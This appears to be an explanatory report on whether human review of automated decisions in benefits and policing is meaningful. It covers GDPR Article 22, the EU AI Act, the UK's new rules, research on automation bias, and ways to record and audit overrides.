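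The Dutch data protection authority has since imposed a much larger sanction, fining Uber €824,990,000 under Article 22 and the GDPR's rules on informing people (European Data Protection Board, *Dutch DPA fines Uber EUR 824 990 000 for unlawful automated decision-making*). Xinhua's *Uber fined 825 mln euros over automated driver deactivations* (2026) reports that the investigation followed complaints from 171 French drivers and covered 2018 to 2022. Uber's systems could suspend drivers automatically for suspected fraud or low ratings. The company said it would appeal.

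### Assumptions about the person in the loop

The EDPS explicitly declined to interpret the law in its September 2025 report, but it rejected assumptions that lawyers and managers often rely on. The two about the technology are that a system will only meet the conditions its designers expected, and that it will pass unusual cases to a person. A welfare system should alert an official when income records conflict with what an applicant declared, but it will do so only if somebody has built in a way to detect the conflict and refer the case.

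The report also rejects the assumptions that automation leaves human judgement unaffected, that reviewers have real authority to disagree, that people and machines together always do better than either alone, and that a decision stops being automated once a human supervises it. One of its examples is HART, a tool that police in Durham, England, introduced in 2017 to predict reoffending. Officers made the final decision about custody or rehabilitation, but they often followed the tool.

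Where reviewers rely heavily on a system's recommendations, the EDPS proposes a "presumption of automation by default". An organisation using such a system would design its oversight as if the system decided alone, without waiting for an applicant to show that the review was inadequate. This is advice about good practice and creates no legal presumption that an applicant could use in court. The EDPS also does not claim that recommendation systems are automated decision-making systems.

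The EDPS calls oversight "meaningful" only when it improves the quality of decisions, but the legal tests are different. Most of the bail judges that Angelova and colleagues studied made worse decisions when they overrode the tool, so their overrides would not meet the EDPS's definition. But the judges had the authority to disagree, considered other information and regularly reached their own conclusions. Article 22 does not require the human to be right, so a court applying it would have little difficulty finding real human involvement.

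### What the EU AI Act will add

The EU AI Act places duties on those who build and use high-risk systems, even when a person makes the final decision. High-risk systems include those that public authorities use to decide who is eligible for essential benefits. Article 14 requires providers to design such systems so that people can oversee them effectively. The people overseeing a system must be able to understand its limits, interpret its output correctly, disregard or reverse that output, and stop the system.

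Article 14 names automation bias and requires that overseers be able to remain aware of the tendency to rely too much on a system's output, particularly when the system gives recommendations for human decisions. Awareness may not be enough, since telling Skitka's students that they had to check the aid's instructions did not stop them from following wrong ones. Under Article 26, organisations that use a high-risk system must also assign its oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. Neither article sets a minimum time for reviewing a case.

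Article 12 of the EU AI Act requires high-risk systems to record events automatically, so that people can identify risks and monitor how the systems work. Organisations must keep the logs they control for at least six months. But a log can meet the requirements of Article 12 without showing whether a caseworker read the file or why they disagreed with the system. For remote biometric identification, such as matching faces from a camera, the log must also identify the people who verified a match.

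Article 15 requires providers of systems that continue to learn after they enter service to eliminate or reduce the risk that biased outputs will influence the data the system later learns from, and to address any feedback loops that remain. This risk closely resembles that of training a model on approvals that its own outputs encouraged. The provision less clearly covers an office that collects a year of overrides and uses them to build a new model, since the original system did not learn while in use.

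None of these duties applies to benefit systems yet. Most of the high-risk rules were due to take effect on 2 August 2026, but the EU postponed them through Regulation 2026/1744, which entered into force on 27 July 2026, according to Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus delays key deadlines, introduces new rules*. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* gives 2 December 2027 as the new date for stand-alone systems in fields such as employment, education, migration and essential services. The new date for AI built into regulated products is 2 August 2028.

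Existing systems may have even longer to comply. The Act, as adopted in 2024, gave those intended for public authorities until 2 August 2030. Avola may never be covered, because the Act's definition of AI is not meant to include software that only carries out rules written by people. Until the new rules apply, Article 22 remains the main EU protection against badly reviewed automated decisions.

### Britain's new rules

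The United Kingdom kept the GDPR after leaving the EU, but the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 replaced Article 22 with four new articles, which have been in force since 5 February 2026. EU law prohibits significant automated decisions unless an exception applies, whereas UK law now generally permits them if the organisation provides safeguards.

- Article 22A defines a solely automated decision as one with "no meaningful human involvement". Anyone assessing this must consider, among other things, how far profiling produced the decision.
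- Article 22B keeps tighter limits on decisions that use sensitive data, such as health or ethnicity. This matters for disability benefits.
- Article 22C contains the safeguards. People must receive information about the decision and be able to make representations, obtain human intervention and contest the result.
- Article 22D lets the government make regulations specifying kinds of cases that do or do not have meaningful human involvement.

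*Meaningful human involvement*, by the UK's data protection regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), gives a recruitment example in which people must consider every candidate, not just those with high scores. Having managers and psychologists help design the scoring model is not enough. An employer that interviews only the top 50 of 1,000 applicants may have no human involvement in rejecting the other 950, however carefully people choose among the 50. The same reasoning could apply to a benefits office that reads only the files its software marks as promising.

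A British office still has a reason to add a nominal reviewer, because it can then claim that Article 22C does not apply. Huq (2026) points out in *The Machine Recommends, the Official Signs* that its safeguards do not cover a decision with meaningful human involvement, even when AI materially influenced it, and argues that an older rule of public law can partly fill this gap.

A decision-maker must ask the right question and take reasonable steps to obtain the information needed to answer it. This rule comes from Lord Diplock's judgment in a 1976 dispute over schools in Tameside, near Manchester. A newly elected council wanted to keep its grammar schools, and the education secretary ordered it to go ahead with a plan to replace them. He doubted that the council could select pupils in time because teachers were threatening not to cooperate, but he had not found out whether it could run a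 reasonable selection process without them.

Huq argues that when officials rely substantially on an AI recommendation, reasonable inquiry includes asking whether the system is suitable and reliable, as well as checking the facts of the case. This argument could be used against a British authority that adopted a tool like the Polish one without testing whether its categories reflected people's chances of finding work.

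Such a challenge would still be hard to win. Later cases mostly let the authority decide how much to investigate, and a court will intervene only if no reasonable authority could have thought it had enough information. Showing that further inquiry would have been sensible isn't enough. The legal scholar Paul Craig questions whether this standard is strict enough for AI. Huq thinks it is adequate, because information about a system's reliability matters more to a rational decision as officials rely more heavily on the system.

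Parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights concluded in its report of 14 September 2026 that the mere presence of a human in the loop was "not enough to constitute meaningful human involvement or intervention". According to Crick (2026), in *Human rights in the loop*, the committee wants reviewers to be informed and independent enough to reach their own view, not one simply shaped by the system's output. Crick, a government scientific adviser writing in a personal capacity, adds that reviewers need permission and practical power to act on that view in the time available.

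The Joint Committee on Human Rights' *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI* (2026) recommends a dedicated AI Bill and a new regulator, but its recommendations do not change the law. According to Privacy International's *PI seeks to inform inquiry of UK Joint Committee on Human Rights*, the government's two-month deadline to respond passed without any commitments.

California's SB 947, signed on 30 September 2026, addresses automated decisions about workers. Separate rules from the state's privacy regulator on automated decision-making will apply from 1 January 2027, Rijo reports.

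### How could someone prove that a review was a sham?

The person who suspects that a human review was a sham usually has the least evidence. An applicant sees a letter with an official's name on it, while the office holds the files, timestamps and instructions. The reviewer may not have written down their reasons. LOTI and Shoosmiths' *Humans in the lead* (2026) explains that data protection law generally covers recorded information, not thoughts, so a request for personal data cannot recover unwritten reasons.

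The burden of proof therefore matters a great deal. Under the GDPR's accountability principle, an organisation must be able to show that it complies with the rules on processing data. In the Uber case, the company's failure to explain the human contribution counted against it. Dutch civil procedure normally requires people to prove the facts their claims depend on, and lecture slides published by Zwenneblog (2023) raise the question of whether the ruling partly reversed that burden. If other courts follow the ruling, an office will need evidence about individual cases, not just a written procedure.

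Timestamps are an obvious place to start. If an official approved 400 proposed refusals in a seven-hour day, they had an average of 63 seconds for each one, even without breaks. If the system also records that the official opened none of the attached documents, it is hard to argue that they considered the evidence. The office might reply that staff had read the files earlier and entered their approvals in a batch, so a claimant would also want the records for the preceding days.

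A low override rate is weaker evidence of inattention, because reviewers of a very accurate system should seldom disagree with it. It is more relevant to the SCHUFA test, which concerns how much the output influences the decision. Even there, agreement doesn't prove influence, because an official and a program may independently reach the same answer when the payslip makes it obvious.

Decisions near a cut-off can help separate the two. Suppose a program scores applicants and proposes refusing anyone below 50, but officials decide every case. They refuse 6 percent of people who score 50 or 51, and 94 percent of those who score 48 or 49. If the two groups are otherwise alike, the proposal probably accounts for most of the difference, and the applicant has strong evidence that it played a determining role. The comparison would mean little if the law set the limit at 50, because officials would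 then be right to treat the groups differently.

A software fault discovered later can provide more direct evidence of rubber-stamping. Suppose an office learns that its software used outdated incomes in 60 cases, although each file contained a recent payslip, and that the same reviewer approved 58 of the 60 results. One bad day is unlikely to explain this. The approvals do not show whether the reviewer was careless, afraid to disagree or badly trained, but for an applicant arguing that nobody exercised meaningful judgement, the reason may matter less than the pattern.

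Instructions and staff records can show whether reviewers had real authority. Relevant examples include a rule that every override needs a manager's approval and an appraisal that counts overrides as mistakes. Reviewers can also testify about how they worked, but they may be reluctant to admit that they signed files without reading them.

Most of this evidence covers many cases, which puts a single applicant at a disadvantage. But a regulator can examine how an organisation treated many people over several years, as the Dutch authority did with Uber. Comparing cases also makes it harder for an organisation to rely on one carefully reviewed file.

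### Must an office check an override before recording it as an error?

None of these rules expressly requires an office to check whether an override was correct before recording it as a system error or a staff mistake. Several impose duties that could apply to that label, but none covers it fully.

| Rule | Applies in December 2026? | Closest duty |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy principle in the GDPR and UK GDPR | Yes | Keep personal data accurate for the purpose for which the office uses them |
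| AI Act, Article 10 | From 2 December 2027 for stand-alone high-risk systems | Make training data as free of errors as possible |
| AI Act, Article 12 | From the same date | Record events automatically, with no duty to establish who was right |
| AI Act, Article 15 | From the same date | Limit feedback loops in systems that continue to learn |
| Tameside duty | Yes, in the UK | Make reasonable inquiries before relying on information |

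Article 10 comes closest to requiring a check on overrides when an office wants to retrain its system. If engineers treat overrides as correct answers in the training data, mistaken overrides become errors in that data. The provider would have to deal with those errors as far as possible, but Article 10 does not require a second official to examine each disputed case. It also covers only data used to develop and test models, so an office could still show staff a list of unverified errors or use one to judge their performance.

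The Tameside duty could apply when a British authority changes its procedures because of such a list. If managers abolished a safeguard after reading that caseworkers had made 40 "mistakes", someone affected could argue that the managers should have checked whether these were mistakes. The claimant would still have to show that no reasonable authority could have relied on the list. That would be hard, because the list may look like ordinary management information.

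The accuracy principle already applies, and it is broader than either because it covers any personal data in the log. The entry "the system proposed refusal and the caseworker granted the benefit" is accurate whoever was right, but "system error" is accurate only if the system made an error. The office could defend that label as a record of the caseworker's opinion, but the defence gets weaker once the office uses the entries to calculate an error rate. A monthly total that identifies nobody is not personal data, so the principle does not protect colleagues who draw the wrong conclusion from it.

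The applicant will rarely complain about a label attached to a decision in their favour. A caseworker has more reason to complain when the office records their override as a mistake, because the entry is about them and may affect their career. The GDPR gives people a right to have inaccurate personal data corrected. To decide a correction request properly, the office would have to reopen the file and establish whether the override was wrong.

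## Which changes to review and record-keeping help?

An office can change how officials review a case and what it records when they disagree with the software. Researchers have run trials of several changes to review, but there seem to be no comparable trials of changes to record-keeping, so the argument for those rests mostly on arithmetic. The trial results also call for some caution, because none of the trials below took place in a benefits office, and most controlled studies of oversight use artificial checking tasks, according to *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026).

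### Deciding before seeing the output

A caseworker can read an application and record a provisional decision before seeing the software's. The software's output then can't influence the first reading of the file, and a caseworker who has already found the recent payslip is less likely to overlook it later. The child-protection teams in Douglas County worked this way, and the score changed only two of their decisions.

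Judging a case before seeing the AI's answer only partly protects reviewers from its influence. *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026) analyses 560 AI-assisted estimates by pathology experts, apparently from the same experiment by Rosbach and colleagues in which experts sometimes abandoned their own figure for the AI's. Each expert had first estimated the share of tumour cells without help. In a statistical model of the final answers, the expert's own estimate had a weight of 0.55 and the AI's figure 0.44, so an expert who first said 40 percent and then saw an AI figure of 60 percent would tend to finish a little below 50. The AI's figure influenced the final answer whether it was better or worse than the expert's, and its influence was stronger under time pressure.

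Splitting the difference is often sensible when nobody can check either estimate, but it is a poor response when a payslip shows that the software's figure is wrong.

Storing the provisional decision also improves the records. If a caseworker provisionally grants 100 applications but switches to refusal in 30 of them after seeing a proposed refusal, an ordinary log records those 30 as agreements. If the office stores the first decisions, it can see where the software changed the caseworker's mind and ask a colleague to check those cases. It also has the unaided decisions that McLaughlin and Spiess recommend studying.

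The main drawback of this method is that it saves little time, because the caseworker still does the whole job. A hurried caseworker could also enter "refuse" on every file and wait for the output. The method doesn't suit fraud flags, since a reviewer who receives a flagged payment already knows that the software marked it as suspicious. An office could address this by mixing in some unflagged payments.

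### Prompts that interrupt quick agreement

*Cognitive forcing functions* are features that interrupt quick, habitual judgement so that a person has to think a case through. They come from fields such as medicine and aviation, according to *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026). A doctor might have to name an alternative before making a final diagnosis. Software for caseworkers could withhold its proposal until the caseworker asks for it, or require the caseworker to give one reason why the proposal might be wrong.

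In *To Trust or to Think* (2021), features of this kind reduced overreliance on AI more than explanations did. But the better people performed with a system, the less they tended to like and trust it. People who enjoy effortful thinking benefited most. The 2026 paper describes a similar trade-off, in which people often found the most effective prompts frustrating or cumbersome. It also notes that too much disruption can make performance worse.

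The uneven benefit is a problem for an office that mainly wants to help its least attentive reviewers. Prompts probably also help only if reviewers have to respond to them. In Skitka's flight simulator, putting the word "Verify" beside every instruction made no difference, and students could ignore it.

### Giving reasons for agreeing too

When reviewers must write a reason only for overriding a decision, agreeing is easier. Requiring a reason either way removes that advantage. Tao, Meyer and Kizilcec (2026) tested this in *Think Before You Accept* with 129 students on a data science course at a US university.

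Each student wrote a short proposal for analysing educational data. GPT-4.1, an older language model, then gave each student eight suggested revisions, four of which the researchers had designed to be bad. One of the bad suggestions recommended a made-up or misapplied theory with fictitious references, and another was wrong about what the results would mean. About half the students only had to accept or reject each suggestion. The others also had to write a brief reason for each decision.

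| | Decision only | Decision and reason |
|---|---|---|
| Flawed suggestions accepted | 65 percent | 41 percent |
| Sound suggestions accepted | 81 percent | 86 percent |
| Students who accepted all eight | 20 of 65 | 10 of 64 |
| Median time for all eight decisions, among students who rejected at least one | 121 seconds | 297 seconds |

The fall in accepted flawed suggestions was statistically significant, but the small rise in accepted sound ones was not. Students therefore became better at telling good advice from bad, rather than rejecting more of everything. When Beck and colleagues made only rejection take more work, workers rejected fewer suggestions.

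Many of the written reasons were thin. Students who accepted flawed suggestions wrote things like "stronger evidence" and "worth adding", or repeated the benefits claimed in the suggestions. Some gave "Not really necessary" as their reason for rejecting every flawed suggestion. Requiring a written reason may have helped mainly by making students pause, but the experiment can't separate the effect of pausing from the effect of writing. Even with this requirement, students accepted two in five of the flawed suggestions.

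The students also did this only once. A caseworker who had to write 60 reasons a day would soon have a set of phrases to paste in. An office could instead ask caseworkers which document settled the case, which takes a few seconds to answer and gives an auditor something to check. If the entry is "March payslip" and the file contains no such payslip, the caseworker probably didn't look. Nobody seems to have tested this version.

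### Time to look

According to the ICO's *Human review*, organisations should give reviewers a manageable caseload and enough time for each task. The EDPS checklist proposes a maximum workload per shift, no other duties during oversight work, breaks for people who make high-stakes or emotionally demanding decisions, and rotation between tasks so that checking doesn't become a habit.

The evidence for these proposals is indirect. In the emissions-checking experiment, Beck and colleagues found that workers who spent longer on the task missed fewer errors but also rejected more correct values. Slower workers were more accurate overall only after the analysis adjusted for differences such as age and attitudes to AI. Without those adjustments, time and accuracy were almost unrelated. The researchers did not assign workers more or less time, so the slower ones may simply have been more conscientious.

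More time also helps less if reviewers use it badly. Faas, Kerstan and colleagues (2025), in *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI*, gave experts in psychology and computer science 20 minutes to check an AI's marks for 82 test answers, or less than 15 seconds per answer. Participants often tried to check every answer and found this ineffective and frustrating. They preferred to concentrate on borderline marks or on the kinds of answer that the AI seemed to handle badly.

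A benefits office could spend a minute on a simple income check and half an hour on a disputed household case. But if reviewers give most of their time to cases where the software reports low confidence, they will give the least attention to the mistakes it makes with high confidence.

Ten extra minutes of review for each of 10,000 applications takes about 1,667 hours, roughly a year's work for one official. That time is well spent if it prevents a few hundred wrongful refusals, but not if reviewers use it to reverse correct outputs.

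### Planting errors on purpose

The EDPS also recommends planting anomalies in reviewers' work and recording how accurately and quickly they respond. An office could take a closed case with a known answer, replace the software's output with a wrong one, put the case back in the queue and remove it before any letter goes out. If a reviewer catches 20 of 50 planted errors, the estimated catch rate is 40 percent, with a margin of error of about 14 percentage points. The queue also needs test cases with correct outputs, because otherwise a reviewer could get a perfect score by rejecting everything.

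Experiments on automation bias measure mistakes in much the same way, so the technique works as a measurement. It is unclear whether it also keeps officials alert over months.

The catch rate depends heavily on which errors the office plants. Beck's workers caught most misspelled values but missed most errors that depended on the counting rules. An office that planted only wrong digits could report a high catch rate even if its staff missed most misreadings of the law. The tests should include both wrong grants and wrong refusals.

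Reviewers may learn to recognise the test files, perhaps because the supposed applicant never calls. If the results affect their appraisals, they may start rejecting anything that looks unusual. The EDPS would allow such tests only if they don't harm the reviewers' performance or the people whose cases are in the queue. It also suggests occasionally testing how reviewers decide without the system, which could show whether they are losing the skill.

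### Logging a disagreement as a disagreement

The easiest change to the records is to label each override "disagreement" instead of "system error" until a second official has examined the case. The ICO already asks organisations to log each override with the reasons for it, and the new label would appear beside those reasons.

This official should not know what the software proposed or what the first reviewer decided, so someone has to remove both from the file. The batch should also mix overrides with agreements, because if it contained only overrides, the official would know that somebody had disputed every output.

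A second opinion is much less useful without these precautions. Beck and colleagues note that studies of data labelling often judge quality by how far people agree, which can overstate quality when everyone has seen the same machine suggestions. The EDPS recommends that at least two people independently oversee decisions with legal or other serious effects, and that organisations record how often these reviewers disagree and use a tie-breaking procedure to settle disputes. Its checklist does not include keeping the second reviewer unaware of the system's output.

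After the checker decides, the office can compare that decision with the other two and file the override under one of four headings.

| Heading | Example | Who should respond |
|---|---|---|
| System error | The software used last year's income although the file held a current payslip | Engineers, or whoever supplies the income data |
| Reviewer error | The caseworker misread the rule on shared homes | Whoever trains the caseworkers |
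| New information | The applicant sent proof of higher rent after the software had run | Staff who design the form, if they could have asked for the proof earlier |
| Legitimate discretion | The law allowed an exception for hardship, and two officials could reasonably differ | Managers, if similar applicants get very different results |

Only cases under the first heading require engineers to fix something. Some cases will fit none of the headings, and the office should leave those unresolved. Somebody outside the team that bought the software should do the sorting, because that team has a reason to file the software's mistakes under "legitimate discretion".

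### Estimating the error rate from 160 files

An office that checks only overrides will miss the wrong outputs that reviewers accepted, so it also needs to check some accepted outputs. In a hypothetical month, caseworkers decide 1,000 applications, overriding the software in 40 and accepting its output in 960. A second official does a blind check of all 40 overrides and a random 120 of the accepted outputs.

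| Group | Cases | Files checked | Outputs found wrong | Estimated wrong outputs in the group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Overrides | 40 | 40 | 22 | 22 |
| Agreements | 960 | 120 | 6 | 48 |
| Total | 1,000 | 160 | 28 | 70 |

Six of the 120 agreements, or 5 percent, had a wrong output. Five percent of all 960 agreements is 48, which brings the estimated total to 70 wrong outputs and the error rate to 7 percent. Counting every override as a system error would have given a rate of 4 percent.

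With *O* overrides and *A* agreements, and with *w*<sub>O</sub> and *w*<sub>A</sub> as the shares of outputs found wrong in each group, the estimate is

error rate = (*Ow*<sub>O</sub> + *Aw*<sub>A</sub>) / (*O* + *A*).

The checker found 28 wrong outputs in 160 files, or 17.5 percent. Without this weighting, that rate would not represent the full caseload, because overrides make up a quarter of those files but only 4 percent of all cases.

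The same checks also measure the performance of the reviewers, who caught 22 of roughly 70 wrong outputs, or 31 percent. If ten of the other 18 overrides were reviewer errors, five reflected new information and three were legitimate discretion, then review corrected 27 decisions (the 22 plus the five based on new information) and made ten wrong.

Six errors are too few for a precise estimate. The true share of wrong outputs among the agreements could plausibly be from 2 to 11 percent, so the overall error rate could be between about 4 and 12 percent. If a check of 480 agreements also found 5 percent wrong, the range for agreements would narrow to roughly 3 to 7 percent. A flat 10 percent sample of all decisions, the EDPS's example rate, would include only about four of the 40 overrides, too few to say much about them.

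The agreements must also be a random selection. If supervisors pick the files that look suspicious, the estimate will be too high.

Even a low rate of mistakes by the checker matters, because most accepted outputs are right. A checker who wrongly marked two in every 100 correct outputs as errors would add about 18 false errors to the estimate for accepted outputs. A third official could guard against this by re-examining the accepted outputs that the checker marked as wrong, only six files in this example.

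At 20 minutes a file, the 160 checks take about 53 hours, or roughly a third of one official's month. A parole board could use the same method to check whether its software had the right criminal records, but a second reader cannot establish what a prisoner who was kept in prison would have done if released.

### Dividing the work between layers

Several proposals from 2025 and 2026 combine these measures by dividing the work among different people. *Keeping an Eye on AI*, for example, separates real-time, systemic and compliance overseers. It also distinguishes three increasingly demanding standards for effective oversight. The lowest is handover, in which a person takes over when the system fails. The next is error detection, and the highest is synergy, in which the person and the system together do better than either would alone. Planted errors can test error detection, but testing for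 synergy also requires knowing how well the person and the system would each have done separately.

The EDPS wants organisations to track override frequency and error detection and report both to management. A change in the override rate is most useful as a reason to investigate. If the rate rose from 4 to 9 percent after a software update, a caseworker might notice only a few odd proposals, but a team with figures for the whole office could run blind checks on cases from before and after the update. The EDPS would also let the people who supervise a system halt it without fear of reprisal when they suspect a wider fault. It recommends reconsidering oversight arrangements after each update, because a change in the system's logic can make earlier training obsolete.

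The EDPS also accepts that lighter oversight may be justified where the risk to people is lower. An office might, for example, have an official decide every case that involves a vulnerable person but check only a sample of routine renewals. This would free time for difficult files. But somebody has to decide who counts as vulnerable, and an office may not know that an applicant is ill or about to be evicted.

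No trial has compared layered review with a single reviewer in a benefits office. The Center for Democracy & Technology and Benefits Tech Advocacy Hub acknowledge that research does not show which techniques suit benefits work or what training reviewers need. Layers can also give less protection than they appear to, because if the systemic and compliance teams both rely on the caseworkers' override counts, neither will notice an error that the caseworkers accept.

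### Ben Green's case against relying on reviewers

All these measures assume that human review is worth improving. Green (2022) argues in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* that governments should stop treating human review as their main protection. Of the 41 policy documents he surveyed, 20 restrict decisions made solely by machine, 14 stress human discretion and seven call for "meaningful" human input. He contends that most research shows people can't reliably do what any of these policies expect. They follow bad advice and override good advice, and explanations can increase their trust in wrong recommendations.

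Green's second objection is that the policies make flawed systems look acceptable. One of his examples is *State v. Loomis* (2016), in which Wisconsin's Supreme Court allowed judges to consult COMPAS, a tool that predicts rearrest, when sentencing. The court worried about the tool's errors and relied on judges' discretion to deal with them. It upheld Loomis's sentence on the grounds that the trial judge would have imposed the same one without the score. Green points out that a score is useless if it is never allowed to change a sentence, since it can improve sentencing only by changing some sentences.

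Green also describes how Detroit police arrested a Black man because of a false facial recognition match. The police chief, who had admitted that the system was wrong 96 percent of the time, blamed "sloppy" detective work. Green places more of the responsibility on the people who chose to use such a system than on the detectives.

Green thinks an agency should improve or stop using a tool that officials frequently have to override. The EDPS now also advises against deploying a system that needs frequent human intervention to work properly.

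Green proposes replacing human oversight as the central safeguard with *institutional oversight*, which has two stages. An agency must first justify in writing why it should use the algorithm. Some uses would be prohibited no matter how accurate the algorithm is. For the rest, the agency would consider how much discretion the decision requires and how trustworthy the algorithm is. It would also have to show that people can oversee the algorithm and make better decisions with it, by running tests with members of the public and then with practitioners. Finally, it would need a plan for monitoring the practitioners afterwards.

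In the second stage, the public or an elected body must approve the agency's report before the agency can use the tool. Green's model at the local level is a 2018 ordinance in Cambridge, Massachusetts, that requires city departments to get the council's approval for surveillance technology.

Caputo (2026), in *Administrative Law's Fourth Settlement*, makes a related proposal for US agencies, which have reported more than 3,600 uses of AI. Each system would have a dossier recording its purpose, evaluation, monitoring and versions. An update that in effect changed the rule the system applies would require a new legal process. Courts would defer to agencies that had audited their AI properly, which would reward testing in a way that Green's plan does not. But a tool could pass an audit of the software alone even if its reviewers accept all its outputs, so the evaluation would need to include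 the people who use it.

A caseworker who reads carefully in Green's laboratory tests may stop doing so with 234 clients and a supervisor who dislikes exceptions, so monitoring after adoption matters at least as much as testing before it. Public approval may also do little for people on benefits if most voters don't depend on the programme. The Center for Democracy & Technology and Benefits Tech Advocacy Hub want current recipients to have a real say in whether an agency adopts a system, which would partly address this problem.

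### What a person still adds

The best reply to Green is that reviewers do catch some errors, and that people want a human to hear them. Staff at the Allegheny hotline corrected for many faulty scores, which Green acknowledges but treats as an exception. He also calls it an open question how far better design could improve oversight, and suggests that asking people for a preliminary decision is promising. The student trial by Tao and colleagues later provided evidence that a small change can make people more discriminating, at least over eight suggestions.

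This reply answers only part of Green's case. Even perfect reviewers would not make an unjust use of a system acceptable, because an accurate tool can still expand surveillance. Good oversight might also make such a tool harder to oppose.

On the value of a hearing, Green himself cites research in which people saw algorithms' decisions as less fair and trustworthy than human ones and found being evaluated by an algorithm dehumanising. *An Analysis of the New EU AI Act* (2025) adds that people are more likely to trust an AI system if they know a human is involved. But this trust depends on what people have been told. If the official merely signs the letter, the trust is misplaced, and Green objects to this kind of false reassurance.

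A real hearing requires an official who listens and can change the result. An applicant can then explain that a former partner has moved out or that a payment was a loan, information the software may not have. This is useful even if the official assesses the existing file no more accurately than the software.

Green's main demand is that agencies presume human oversight doesn't work until they show that it does. He does not want to remove people from these decisions. A benefits office could still offer every refused applicant a conversation with someone who can reverse the refusal, but it couldn't cite those conversations as proof that its software was safe.
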